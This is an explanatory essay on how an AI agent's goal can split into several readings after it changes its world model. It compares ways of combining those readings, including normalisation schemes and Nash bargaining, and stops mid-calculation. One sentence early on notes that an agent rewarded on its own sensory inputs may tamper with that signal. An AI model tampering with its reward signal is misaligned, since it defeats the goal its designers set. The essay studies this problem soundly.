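# Bargaining, voting and normalisation among rival readings of one goal

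## How one goal comes to have several readings

An agent's goal is usually written in the terms of the agent's picture of how the world works. When the agent adopts a better picture, there may be several ways to translate the goal into the new terms. These translations, called *readings* of the goal, give the same verdict on every situation the agent has met before but different verdicts on situations it has yet to meet. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty have proposed that a person unsure which moral theory is right should add up the theories' scores, or treat the theories as parties that bargain or vote. The same schemes could in principle settle what an agent does when the readings of its goal disagree.

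The word "death" came to have more than one reading when surgeons learned to stop a heart and start it again. Before the twentieth century, it meant that the heart had stopped, which was easy to check and came with the other marks of death (permanent unresponsiveness, a decaying brain). *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical police AI that keeps the old definition and so arrests transplant surgeons for causing deaths. People now generally define death as brain death. They could change the definition because they had some idea why death mattered to them, which a machine that holds only the definition lacks.

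### World models and utility functions

A *world model* is whatever an agent uses to predict the results of its actions. In the simplest formal version, it lists the states the world can be in and gives, for each action, the probability that the action takes the world from one state to another. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that the choices of a sufficiently capable agent determine such a model, even if nobody wrote one into the agent. In the proof, the agent repeatedly chooses between two goals. It can press one button and then see a certain action produce a certain result at most k times in n attempts, or press a second button and then see that result more than k times. The button it presses shows which outcome it expects. Varying k to find where the agent switches buttons gives an estimate of the result's probability, to within a bounded error.

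The goal comes from a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent should prefer. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent multiplies each number by its probability and adds the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A doctor has one drug that will relieve a patient's skin complaint without curing it. She also has two others, one that will cure him and one that will kill him, but she cannot tell which is which. If a cure is worth 100, relief 90 and death −100, the first drug has an expected utility of 90 and each of the others has 0. She should prescribe the first drug, even though she knows that one of the others is better.

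The zero and the unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. Adding 50 to every utility, or doubling them all, doesn't change the agent's choices.

### Carrying a goal across

A utility function takes the states of a particular model as its input, so it can become undefined when the model changes. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) is an early formal treatment of this problem. (An "ontology" is the set of things a model contains.) For example, an agent that models the world with classical physics might have the task of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Its utility depends on temperature, which depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model may not mention them at all. A designer could avoid the crisis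 by defining utility over the agent's own sensory inputs, which remain defined under any model. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because builders care about what happens in the world, and an agent that pursues a signal may tamper with it.

The paper's remedy is a map, φ, from the states of the new model to the states of the old. The agent can then score a new state by finding the old state it corresponds to and looking up its value. The map may be probabilistic, sending one new state to several old ones with a probability attached to each. A second map, φ⁻¹, runs the other way. To pick a good pair, de Blanc requires that each model be able to simulate the other. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting the effect of an action there, and translating the prediction back should give a result close to the new model's direct prediction. The same must hold in the opposite direction,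 and the two models' predictions of what the agent will observe should also agree. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, scores the mismatches, and a hill-climbing program adjusts both maps to make the total small.

De Blanc tried this on a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four places, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can step left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that there are five places. The right end seems the most plausible place to stand now, though De Blanc concedes that, at a stretch, one could argue for the place one step short of it, since the corridor is longer than expected. The program found several local optima, which are pairs of maps that no small adjustment improves. The best from ten runs matched the new right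 end to the old one, so the translated goal gives 1 to the right end and 0 to everywhere else.

The map sends the new third place, in the middle of the longer corridor, to the old second place with probability 0.503 and to the old third place with probability 0.496. If the original goal had been to stand in the second place, the new third place would have been worth about half as much. The procedure would have averaged two readings, though nobody had argued that averaging was right. De Blanc calls the method "ad-hoc", notes that it is intractable for large models, and offers it as a starting point for the subject.

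A better map would not remove every ambiguity of this kind. *Ontology identification*, an essay on how to give an AI a goal about the outside world, considers a machine whose task is to make as much diamond as possible, with diamond defined as carbon atoms each bound to four other carbon atoms. Its programmers know atomic physics but nothing about the nucleus. The machine then discovers neutrons and learns that carbon-14 has two more of them than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds. The original definition does not settle whether carbon-14 diamond counts, because it does not distinguish between kinds of carbon. However the machine rewrites the definition, it decides a question of value, much as people do when they decide whether "person" includes chimpanzees.

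Some concepts are sure to carry over from one model to another. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) works out which ones, for two models that make the same predictions about some set of observations but explain them with different hidden variables. A hidden variable in the first model is guaranteed to be computable from the hidden variables of the second, whatever those are, if and only if the observations are independent of one another once the variable's value is known and each observation alone is enough to reveal that value. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions. Any chunk of the gas reveals the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the molecules in one chunk provide no information about those in a distant one. A concept that fails the conditions may still translate, but there is no guarantee. Because the theorem assumes that the models' predictions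 agree, it fits a change of description better than a discovery that overturns old predictions.

### Splintering

Stuart Armstrong, formerly a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, has studied cases where translation leaves several candidates. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he says that an old concept sometimes has one real successor and sometimes more. The everyday concept of hot and cold has two, the quantity physicists measure and the sensation people feel. Armstrong explains in *Reward splintering for AI design* (2021) that most labels stand for bundles of features that happen to occur together. When those features stop occurring together, the label splinters into several possible meanings, and so does any goal built on it.

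In the worked example, the goal is happiness. After interacting with an AI, each person clicks to report being either happy or disappointed with the interaction. The designers give the AI a reward of 1 for a happy click and 0 for a disappointed one. Later the AI learns to detect smiles and finds that, in its training data, they match the reward almost perfectly. At this stage the ambiguity is harmless, since whatever raises clicks also raises smiles. Then the AI meets people who smile but leave before the survey, and bored people who click at random. Raising clicks and raising smiles now require different behaviour, and the AI cannot tell from its training data which of them the reward was about.

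There are far more than two candidates. Write c for the click and s for the smile, each 0 or 1. If the two were always equal in training, then αc + (1 − α)s fits the data perfectly for every value of α. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) represents what a person values as a weighted sum of features and gives a general result: the person's feedback determines the weights if the combinations of features they believe they are seeing linearly span all the combinations that can occur. Training cases in which click and smile are always equal span only a single line, and a click without a smile lies off that line, so these cases don't meet the condition.

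*Reward splintering for AI design* also proposes a way to measure how much the disagreement matters. Let R be the reward as given on the training data and r a candidate reading. The reading's fit is

f(r) = exp(−d(r, R) − c(r)),

where d is the distance between r and R on the training data and c(r), a different c from the click above, is the complexity of r. Readings that match the data and are simple to state get more weight. Let m(r) be the most that the agent could expect to achieve, by the lights of r, if it devoted itself entirely to r. The divergence is

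Σ f(r)·m(r) − m(Σ f(r)·r).

The first term adds up the best results the agent could achieve by serving each reading alone. The second is the best result it can achieve for the weighted mix with a single policy. The difference is zero when one policy is best for every reading, and it grows as serving one reading does more harm to the others. If the difference passes some threshold, the agent should conclude that its goal has splintered.

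An agent with several readings of its goal can ask people for more labels, ideally about cases that separate readings which fit the existing labels well but are hard to satisfy together. More learning can also reunite readings. For example, an AI told to make people happy and to enforce the law may find that both were instances of what its programmers approve of. But Armstrong expects questions to stop helping eventually. An agent that can predict the answer to each question is close to choosing its own goal by choosing what to ask. When questions no longer help, the agent falls back on a conservative mix of the remaining readings. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong describes that mix as a placeholder for a method not yet developed, and grants that it fails when exactly what is valuable under one reading is abhorrent under another.

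### An older problem of the same shape

People can be unsure about morality, much as an agent can be unsure about its goal. In the seventeenth century, theologians disagreed about how to act under such uncertainty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Jansenists held that one must avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong, while the Jesuits permitted an act if the principle allowing it was at least as probable as the principle against it. Philosophers returned to the question late in the twentieth century, and in earnest after Ted Lockhart's book *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000). One answer, "My Favourite Theory", is to follow the theory in which one has the highest *credence*, meaning the one that seems most likely to be right, and ignore the rest. Another is to weight each theory's verdict by its credence and add the results, as the doctor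 did with the drugs, but this works only if the theories share a scale.

*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) starts by comparing a person torn between moral theories to a group whose members disagree but can only act as one. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) makes that group a parliament. Readings of a goal look easier to handle than moral theories in one way, because each reading here is a utility function, while some moral theories only sort acts into permitted and forbidden, with no measure of how much worse one act is than another. But credences are harder to interpret for readings. A credence of 0.6 in a reading makes sense if there is a fact about what the goal's author meant, and there may be no such fact where the author never imagined the case. The 0.6 would then be a weight for how well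 the reading fits, and an argument that treats it as a probability of being right would need a new defence.

### Four options and two readings

Suppose the AI in the happiness example is left with two readings. Reading 1 counts clicks and has credence 0.6; reading 2 counts smiles and has credence 0.4. Option A maximises clicks, B maximises smiles, C does fairly well on both, and N is doing nothing. The utilities are made up for illustration.

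| Option | Reading 1 (credence 0.6) | Reading 2 (credence 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 8 | 6 |
| N (do nothing) | 5 | 8 |

The numbers have a definite meaning within each column. A *lottery* is an option that leaves the choice to chance, such as A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. On reading 1, that lottery is worth 8, so it is exactly as good as C for certain. On reading 2, C is exactly as good as a lottery with a 0.6 chance of B and a 0.4 chance of A. The table gives no way to compare a point in one column with a point in the other.

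Under the *favourite-reading rule*, the agent chooses the option that is best on the most probable reading and ignores the other readings. The rule has able defenders. In this case, the agent picks A. But it has a credence of 0.4 in reading 2, and if that reading is right, A is the worst option on the list.

The *veto rule* errs the other way, toward caution. Under this rule, the agent leaves the default, here N, only for an option that ranks no lower than N on any reading. A is blocked because it scores 0 on reading 2, where N scores 8. B is blocked because it scores 0 on reading 1, where N scores 5. C is a clear gain on reading 1, but it is blocked because it scores 6 on reading 2, against 8 for N. So the agent does nothing, which is called *paralysis*. The more readings an agent entertains, the more likely it is that any given alternative will rank below the default on at least one of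 them.

A fair coin toss between A and B is a poor way to break the deadlock. It is worth 5 on each reading, while C is worth more on both, and N is worth the same on reading 1 and more on reading 2. A change that is worse on no reading and better on at least one is a *Pareto improvement*. The options and lotteries that allow no such improvement make up the *Pareto frontier*. With reading 1 on the horizontal axis and reading 2 on the vertical, the frontier is a bent line from A through C and N to B, and the coin toss falls well inside it.

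N, however, lies on the line. The closest alternative is a coin toss between C and B, which matches N's 8 on reading 2 but is worth only 4 on reading 1, where N is worth 5. Every other lottery worth at least 8 on reading 2 is also worth less than N on reading 1. So the veto rule would stay at N even if the agent could randomise freely. Looking for Pareto improvements doesn't help to choose among the four options either, since all of them are on the frontier. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt study a case with nearly the same structure, in which the extreme options are worth (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a compromise is worth (0.7, 0.7).

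Armstrong's measure detects the conflict. Each reading would achieve 10 if left to itself, so the first term, weighted by the credences, is 10. The best single choice for the mix is C, which scores 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 6 = 7.2, so the divergence is 2.8. But this calculation assumes that both columns use the same unit. Doubling every number in reading 2's column changes none of its preferences, yet it raises the divergence to 4.4.

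C looks like the sensible choice because, like the doctor's modest drug, it is best on neither reading but far from disastrous on both. One simple rule selects C, but only because of where the zero in reading 1's scores happens to be. The rule is to choose the option whose lower score is highest, a blunt version of the "smooth minimums" that *Reward splintering for AI design* suggests as a first, over-cautious form of conservatism. The lower scores are 0 for A, 0 for B, 6 for C and 5 for N, so C wins. Adding 5 to every score in reading 1's column again changes no preference, but the lower scores become 0, 5, 6 and 8, so the rule selects N, doing nothing, again. Is there a scheme that selects C for good reasons that still hold when the same preferences are written in different numbers?

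## Adding the readings on a common scale

An agent with several readings of its goal can score its options as the doctor scored her drugs, by weighting and adding. Writing pᵢ for the credence in reading i and uᵢ(o) for the utility of option o on that reading, the agent chooses the option with the highest value of

Σ pᵢ·uᵢ(o).

Philosophers call this sum the option's *expected choiceworthiness*. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it, according to some moral theory. With the numbers in the table of four options, C scores 7.2, N scores 6.2, A scores 6 and B scores 4, so the agent picks C.

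### The case for adding

MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, argue that people use the same decision theory for doubts about biology, the weather and many other subjects, so a separate rule for moral doubts would need a special justification. The fact that moral truths, if there are any, could not have been otherwise is not enough, because the same holds for mathematical truths, and it still makes sense to talk about their chances. For example, someone who has not worked out the 1000th digit of π should pay up to $1 for a bet that returns $10 if the digit is a 7.

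They also describe a diner who is certain that eating a person is wrong but unsure whether a chicken counts as a person. She cannot tell whether her doubt is factual, about what chickens experience, or moral, about what makes something a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, she might have to work hard to find out which kind she had before deciding whether to eat the chicken. The AI in the happiness example could easily be in the same position. When someone smiles and leaves without clicking, the AI may not know whether it is unsure about that person's state of mind or about what its goal means.

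This argument works less well for readings than for moral theories. The digit of π has a definite value whether or not anyone has calculated it, but a credence in a reading may only measure how well the reading fits. The other arguments for adding are safer here because they need only weights.

Adding takes account of how much is at stake. Suppose an act is slightly wrong according to a theory with credence 0.51, while the only alternative is gravely wrong according to a theory with credence 0.49. The favourite-reading rule chooses the alternative, which looks reckless. Adding can also recommend a compromise. In another of MacAskill and Ord's cases, a doctor has one dose of a drug and two dying patients, a woman and a chimpanzee. Giving the woman the whole dose would leave her with a welfare of 50, giving it all to the chimpanzee would leave it with 100, and splitting it would leave each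 with 49. The doctor thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts fully and that it counts for nothing. Splitting the dose has an expected value of 73.5, compared with 50 for giving it all to either patient, even though she is certain that splitting is not the best act. A rule that always follows one theory or another can never recommend splitting.

The favourite-reading rule also depends on how finely the agent distinguishes its readings. Someone with credence 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a rival theory follows utilitarianism. If she then notices that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions and gives each 0.3, the rival becomes her favourite. The problem is acute for an agent with the click-and-smile goal, because it has a separate reading for every value of α. The sum does not change when a reading splits into versions that agree about the options at hand,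 because their contributions add up to that of the original reading.

The remaining argument comes from the axioms of expected utility theory, which are conditions for coherent preferences over lotteries. The preferences must rank every pair of lotteries without cycles. If p is better than q, then a mixture of p with some third lottery must be better than the same mixture with q in place of p (independence). If a is better than b and b is better than c, some lottery between a and c must be better than b and another must be worse (continuity). The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that these axioms lead to adding. As Karni and Weymark (2024) state the theorem in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, if the preferences of a group and each of its members obey the axioms, and the group always favours a Pareto improvement, then the group must rank lotteries by a weighted sum of its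 members' utilities. Riedener (2020) proves a version for uncertainty between theories of value in *An axiomatic approach to axiological uncertainty*.

Rules that do not add break one of these conditions in some cases. One such rule is to choose whichever option is most likely to be the best available. MacAskill and Ord give an example with three theories of nearly equal credence, in which this rule leads an agent to swap A for B, then B for C, then C for A′, which is worse than A according to all three theories. The favourite-reading rule breaks continuity if the agent lets its second-favourite reading settle ties. Suppose the favourite reading ranks a and b equally and c below them, while the second ranks a above b and ranks b and c equally. The agent then prefers a to b and b to c. But a lottery between a and c is worse than b on the favourite reading, however small the chance of c, so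 the agent never prefers such a lottery to b.

### The missing unit

Harsanyi's theorem says that the agent should use some set of weights, but not which one. Multiplying every number in reading 2's column by 10 leaves its preferences as they were, and the totals become 40 for B, 35 for N, 28.8 for C and 6 for A. The agent now picks B. If it divides the column by 10 instead, A wins with 6, ahead of C with 5.04. Let k be the factor by which the agent multiplies reading 2's column. Then the best option is

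- A if k is below 0.5,
- C if k is between 0.5 and 2.25,
- N if k is between 2.25 and 3.75,
- B if k is above 3.75.

Every option in the table, including doing nothing, is best for some choice of unit. Adding the readings rules out only choices inside the Pareto frontier, such as the coin toss between A and B. Moving the zero of a scale does not change which option is best.

The chimpanzee case had a common unit because both views in it put the same value on the woman's welfare. MacAskill and Ord defend expected choiceworthiness only where such comparisons between views exist. With Riedener's theorem, we can understand the comparisons as set by whatever unit makes sense of the agent's overall preferences. An agent that already preferred C to the other three options could infer that k lies between 0.5 and 2.25. But an agent that needs a scheme for combining its readings does not have overall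 preferences yet.

### Ways to fix the unit

*Normalisation* means dividing each reading's utilities by a number sᵢ, calculated from those utilities, so that the results can be added. The agent then maximises Σ pᵢ·uᵢ(o)/sᵢ. Let n be the number of options and μᵢ the average of reading i's utilities over them. The main proposals for sᵢ are as follows.

- **Range normalisation** divides by the difference between the best and the worst option, sᵢ = max uᵢ − min uᵢ. This makes the distance from worst to best equal for all readings. In the example, the divisor is 10 for both.
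- **Mean-to-maximum normalisation** uses sᵢ = max uᵢ − μᵢ. It equalises what each reading stands to gain when the agent moves from an option picked at random to the best one. The divisors are 4.25 for reading 1 and 4 for reading 2.
- **Mean-difference normalisation** uses sᵢ = (1/n²) Σⱼ Σₖ |uᵢ(oⱼ) − uᵢ(oₖ)|, the average gap between two options drawn at random, with repeats allowed. The divisors are 4.125 and 4.
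- **Variance normalisation** uses sᵢ = √[(1/n) Σⱼ (uᵢ(oⱼ) − μᵢ)²], which is the standard deviation. It equalises how widely the utilities spread around their average. The divisors are about 3.77 and 3.74.

A reading that ranks all options equally would have a divisor of zero, so the agent does not rescale it. Such a reading cannot affect the choice anyway.

Ted Lockhart proposed range normalisation for moral theories under the name "Principle of Equity among Moral Theories". The philosopher Andrew Sepielli mentioned mean-to-maximum normalisation only to show that Lockhart's choice was arbitrary. The economist Amartya Sen had earlier made a similar point with a method that amounts to equalising the distance from the minimum to the mean. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) added the mean-difference and variance methods in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic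 comparisons* and argued for variance.

To apply variance normalisation to the four options, start with reading 1. Its utilities are 10, 0, 8 and 5, with an average of 5.75. The squared distances from that average add up to 56.75. A quarter of this is about 14.19, and its square root is about 3.77. Reading 2's utilities average 6, their squared distances add up to 56, and the standard deviation is the square root of 14, about 3.74. Dividing each column by its own standard deviation and weighting by credence gives these totals:

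| Option | Reading 1 ÷ 3.77 | Reading 2 ÷ 3.74 | 0.6 × first + 0.4 × second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.65 | 0 | 1.59 |
| B | 0 | 2.67 | 1.07 |
| C | 2.12 | 1.60 | 1.92 |
| N | 1.33 | 2.14 | 1.65 |

C wins, and it would still win if the same preferences were written on a different scale. For example, doubling reading 2's column also doubles its standard deviation, so the quotients stay the same. Many statisticians would also subtract each column's average from its entries before dividing, which gives z-scores, a standard way to compare quantities measured in different units. That would shift all four totals by the same amount, so C would still win.

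The other methods also choose C. Each amounts to picking a value of k, and here these values range from 1 to about 1.06, well inside the interval where C is best. So the example cannot show which method to prefer.

### Equal say

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord judge the methods by a principle they call *equal say*: theories with equal credence should have equal influence over what the agent does. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a 2018 blog post by Armstrong, gives a simple example of what can otherwise go wrong. Suppose someone has credence 0.99 in average utilitarianism, which values the average welfare of everyone alive, and 0.01 in total utilitarianism, which values the sum. In an empty universe, she can create one person with welfare 2 or a thousand people with welfare 1 each. Adding the raw numbers, weighted by credence, gives 2 for the one person and 10.99 for the thousand.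 Total utilitarianism determines the result, despite her low credence in it, because the calculation matched the two theories in a world with one inhabitant. Had she matched them in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people, average utilitarianism would have determined nearly every real decision, even if she had thought it very unlikely.

Sepielli objects that fairness is owed to people, not to theories, and that if a theory implies that little is at stake, the calculation should reflect that. This is a good objection to using equal say to discover how theories really compare, and the three proponents of variance disagree about whether it can be used that way. The objection is weaker if there is no fact about how the theories compare. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) points out that, without such a fact, nothing could make the stakes higher in general on one theory than on another, so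 the agent needs a scale that is not biased towards either. There may often be no such fact about readings of a goal, although their agreement about old cases might provide a common unit.

Mean-to-maximum normalisation can fail to give equal say to two theories that are mirror images of each other. For example, one theory might give nine of ten options 0 and the last −10, while the other gives nine of them 0 and the last +10. It is hard to see why either should have more influence. But the distance from the average to the maximum is 1 on the first theory and 9 on the second, so normalisation makes the first theory's differences nine times as large as the second's. Sen's method instead makes the second theory's differences nine times as large as the first's. Range and variance normalisation treat the theories alike, because both have a range of 10 and a standard deviation of 3.

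Range normalisation gives poor results in other cases because it depends only on the two most extreme options. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord imagine a woman with credence 0.01 in an absolute ban on lying and 0.99 in a utilitarian theory whose possible outcomes range from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer comes to her door, and a lie would save her family. The ban sorts acts into only two groups, so the difference between lying and not lying spans its entire range, whereas saving a family spans a minute part of the utilitarian range. Range normalisation therefore implies that she should not lie, even if her credence in the ban were 0.000001%.

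Variance normalisation reduces the ban's influence relative to the utilitarian theory, but whether it does so enough depends on how common extreme options are. Suppose there are four people in the family, and a few options have values of plus or minus ten billion lives while the rest have values near zero. The ban divides the options into two groups, which lie at least two standard deviations apart however many options are in each. The lie wins only if the utilitarian standard deviation is below about 200 lives, which requires fewer than about four options in 10¹⁶ to be extreme. If extreme options are more common than that, the lie loses under variance normalisation too, and she should leave her family to the murderer.

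### The geometric argument

A few cases are not enough to show which method is best, so Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord also try to define "say" mathematically. One of their definitions treats a utility function as a point in space. With two options, the utility of the first is the horizontal coordinate and the utility of the second is the vertical one. With four options there are four coordinates, so reading 1 is the point (10, 0, 8, 5).

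A function that gives every option the same utility has no influence on any choice. These functions lie on the diagonal line where all coordinates are equal. Shrinking a theory's utilities towards zero moves its point towards the diagonal and reduces its influence. Doubling all the differences between options doubles the theory's distance from the diagonal and its influence. The proposal is to measure a theory's influence by this distance and rescale every theory so that all the distances are equal.

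The closest point on the diagonal is the one whose coordinates all equal the theory's average, μ. By Pythagoras, the distance to it is

√[Σⱼ (u(oⱼ) − μ)²] = √n·σ,

where σ is the standard deviation. For reading 1 the distance is √56.75, or about 7.53, and for reading 2 it is √56, or about 7.48. The published proof equates the distance with the standard deviation itself and omits the factor √n, but this does no harm, since n is the same for every theory. Equal distances therefore mean equal variances.

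The result depends on measuring distance in a straight line. If distance is instead the sum of the differences along each coordinate, the same reasoning leads to equalising the average distance from the median. If it is the largest single difference, the reasoning leads back to range normalisation. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer straight-line distance because it is the only one in this family that treats all directions in the space alike, though they concede that it is not obviously the right choice. Their reason is weak. All three distances already treat the options alike, because relabelling the options changes nothing. Straight-line distance is also unaffected by rotations that mix one option's coordinate with another's, but it is unclear why a measure of influence over choices should be.

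### The voting-power argument

The other definition comes from the study of elections, where a voter's power is the chance that her vote decides the result. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord consider an agent that has no idea how its credences will be distributed among theories, and ask what happens when it adds a tiny credence ε to some theory T.

Suppose option A is slightly ahead of option B on the agent's other credences, but B scores higher on T. Adding T reverses the order only if A's lead is smaller than roughly ε times the difference between the two options on T. If all small leads are about equally likely, the chance of a reversal is proportional to that difference. Averaged over all pairs of options, the chance is proportional to the mean difference on T, so giving each reading an equal chance of deciding the outcome requires normalising by mean difference.

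But reversing some decisions matters more than reversing others. Under utilitarianism, whether a million people die matters far more than whether someone gets a pinprick. The value of a reversal, according to T, is again the difference between the two options, so multiplying it by the chance of a reversal gives the squared difference. The average squared difference over all pairs is twice the variance. Equal expected gains therefore require equal variances.

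A circularity remains, because the gain is measured in T's own unit, which the method is supposed to supply. The solution is to require the same scale for measuring gains as for making decisions. Doubling T's scale then doubles both the chance and the value, which quadruples the expected gain, so only one scale gives each theory the required amount. This is consistent, but it assumes that one normalised unit of gain counts the same for every theory. The version that ends in mean differences compares only probabilities and doesn't need that assumption. Both versions equalise influence under near-total ignorance about the other theories. An agent with two known readings and four known options is not that ignorant, and variance normalisation does not guarantee the readings equal influence over its particular choice.

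Variance is the only method that both definitions can support, and on that basis Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord tentatively call it the best of its kind. Economists have reached range normalisation in a similar way. Karni and Weymark count six earlier axiomatic derivations of it, one of them now in doubt, and add their own. They equate each lottery with a chance of the person's best outcome, with the worst outcome otherwise, and measure the strength of a preference between two lotteries by the difference between those chances. On reading 1, for example, C is worth a 0.8 chance of A and N is worth a 0.5 chance, so the preference for C over N has strength 0.3. Karni and Weymark's new axiom requires the group to be indifferent when two people have opposite preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent. Together with Harsanyi's axioms, it implies that the group should add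 utilities normalised by range. They acknowledge that their measure of strength is an ethical judgement, and the definitions of "say" in the variance arguments involve the same sort of judgement.

### Armstrong's dissent

Armstrong worked on these methods with the same three philosophers but reached different preferences. In the 2018 post he writes that "in a certain sense, this work failed", because they found no normalisation that was clearly superior to the others in every way. He likes mean-to-maximum best because he can say what it means. The mean is the value a reading gets from an agent that acts at random, and the maximum is the value it gets from an agent devoted to it. He thinks an agent's job is to move the world from the first to the second. He sees no comparable reason for the worst possible outcome to affect the scale, as it does in range normalisation, and suspects that letting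 it do so invites extortion. He says he does not fully understand what variance normalisation means, but reports that Cotton-Barratt showed it resists misreporting in some circumstances.

On formal properties, however, Armstrong finds that range normalisation, which he calls the "dumbest" method, does best. Like variance normalisation, but unlike mean-to-maximum, it gives a utility function and its exact opposite the same scale. It is the only one of the methods unaffected by adding a duplicate of an existing option. It also passes a test that variance normalisation fails, involving information irrelevant to every reading.

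Suppose an agent will find itself in one of two equally likely situations and has two possible acts in each. Reading 1 assigns 1 or 0 to the act chosen in the first situation and is indifferent about the second, while reading 2 does the reverse. Counting each complete plan as an option, both readings have a standard deviation of 0.25. Now suppose that in the second situation the agent will also notice whether a distant star looks slightly red or slightly blue, each with equal probability. Its plans can now specify a different act for each colour. This adds plans that score in the middle on reading 2, so that reading's standard deviation falls to about 0.18. Variance normalisation divides by the standard deviation, so it now gives reading 2 about 41% more weight, even though the star's colour is irrelevant to both readings. Range normalisation gives the same weights as before, because the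 best and worst plans are worth the same. Armstrong calls variance normalisation's sensitivity to irrelevant details "a big worry", since an agent can never list them all. But variance has a practical advantage, as a commenter on the post pointed out, because an agent can estimate it from a sample of options, whereas finding the best and worst may require searching through all of them.

By 2019 Armstrong was dissatisfied with the random agent in mean-to-maximum, which may act in ways that make no sense on any reading. *Best utility normalisation method to date* replaces it with a "random dictator", a lottery that picks one reading with probability equal to its credence and then does whatever is best on that reading. Each reading's divisor becomes its best result minus its expected result under this lottery. In the example, the lottery gives A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4,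 so it is worth 6 on reading 1 and 4 on reading 2, and the divisors are 4 and 6. C still wins, with 1.6 against 1.5 for A.

The margin is narrow because of a flaw Armstrong identified. The more probable reading already does well under the lottery, so it has a smaller divisor, and its higher credence then counts a second time in the sum. With credences of 0.9 and 0.1 and the same utilities, the ratio of the two weights would be 81 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. Under range normalisation, the agent in the example switches from C to A when its credence in reading 1 passes 0.75. With the random dictator as the baseline, it switches at about 0.63.

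## Nash bargaining between readings

Two people can agree on a trade without working out which of them enjoys things more. If an agent could settle the differences between its readings in the same way, it would not need a common unit. The mathematician John Nash gave a theory of such agreements in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). In his example, Bill and Jack have no money but can swap belongings. Bill has a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack has a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Each man has a utility for each object, and many swaps would leave both better off. Under Nash's solution, Bill hands over everything except the box, and Jack everything except the hat. Bill receives objects worth 20 on his own scale for objects worth 8, a gain of 12. Jack receives objects worth 9 on his scale for objects worth 4, a gain of 5. The product of the two gains is 60, and no other swap has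 a higher product.

Jack ends up with the ball, which has a utility of 2 for Bill and 1 for Jack. These utilities are on separate scales, so comparing them can't show that the outcome is wasteful.

### Nash's axioms

A *bargaining problem* consists of a set of possible agreements, including lotteries, and a *disagreement point*, which is the utility each bargainer receives if they fail to agree. If Bill and Jack fail to agree, each keeps what he has. Nash sets out conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet and proves that only one rule meets them all.

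Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, state the conditions as four axioms. Changing the zero or unit of one bargainer's utilities must not change the agreement. The agreement must leave no room for a Pareto improvement. If the problem is the same for both bargainers, they must do equally well. The fourth axiom, *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, is that removing an option they would not have chosen must not change what they choose. Nash defends this axiom by arguing that two people who would settle on a certain bargain with many others available should be willing to agree in advance to ignore some of the others.

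The proof starts from the available point with the largest product of gains, with each bargainer's unit chosen so that both gains equal 1 there. No available point can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because a lottery with a small chance of such a point and a large chance of (1, 1) would have a product of gains above 1, the maximum. All the available points therefore fit inside a square that is symmetrical between the bargainers and has one side on the line where the gains add up to 2. Within the square, (1, 1) is the only agreement that treats both bargainers alike and leaves no room for a Pareto improvement. Restricting the square to the options that are actually available removes only points that the bargainers would not have chosen, so (1, 1) is still the agreement.

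Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, also derives a solution from a model of the negotiation. That is useful for predicting what people will do, but readings of a goal don't negotiate, so for an agent with several readings the axioms have to be justified independently, as conditions for a good compromise. The symmetry axiom needs a new defence here, because Nash took it to express equal bargaining skill. The obvious replacement is equal say, the principle behind variance normalisation.

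### Credences as exponents

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt put moral theories in the place of Nash's bargainers. Since one theory may be more probable than another, they use a version of the rule in which the credences are exponents. Writing dᵢ for the value of the disagreement point on reading i, the agent chooses the option or lottery that maximises

Π (uᵢ(o) − dᵢ)^pᵢ,

where Π means that the terms for all the readings are multiplied together. The agent considers only options that are at least as good as the disagreement point on every reading.

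The exponents follow from Nash's original rule. Five equal bargainers can represent credences of 0.6 and 0.4 if three have the utilities of reading 1 and two have those of reading 2. If x is the gain on reading 1 and y the gain on reading 2, the original rule maximises x³y². This is the fifth power of x^0.6·y^0.4, so the same option maximises both.

When people bargain, the disagreement point is whatever would happen if the talks failed. Nothing corresponds to this for moral theories, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat it as something to be chosen, and they consider several candidates. One is the lowest value that each theory assigns to anything on the Pareto frontier. In the example with clicks and smiles, that is 0 for both readings. A gains nothing on reading 2 and B gains nothing on reading 1, so each has a product of 0, which rules them out. For the other two options, it is easier to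 compare the logarithms of the products:

- C scores 0.6 ln 8 + 0.4 ln 6, or about 1.96.
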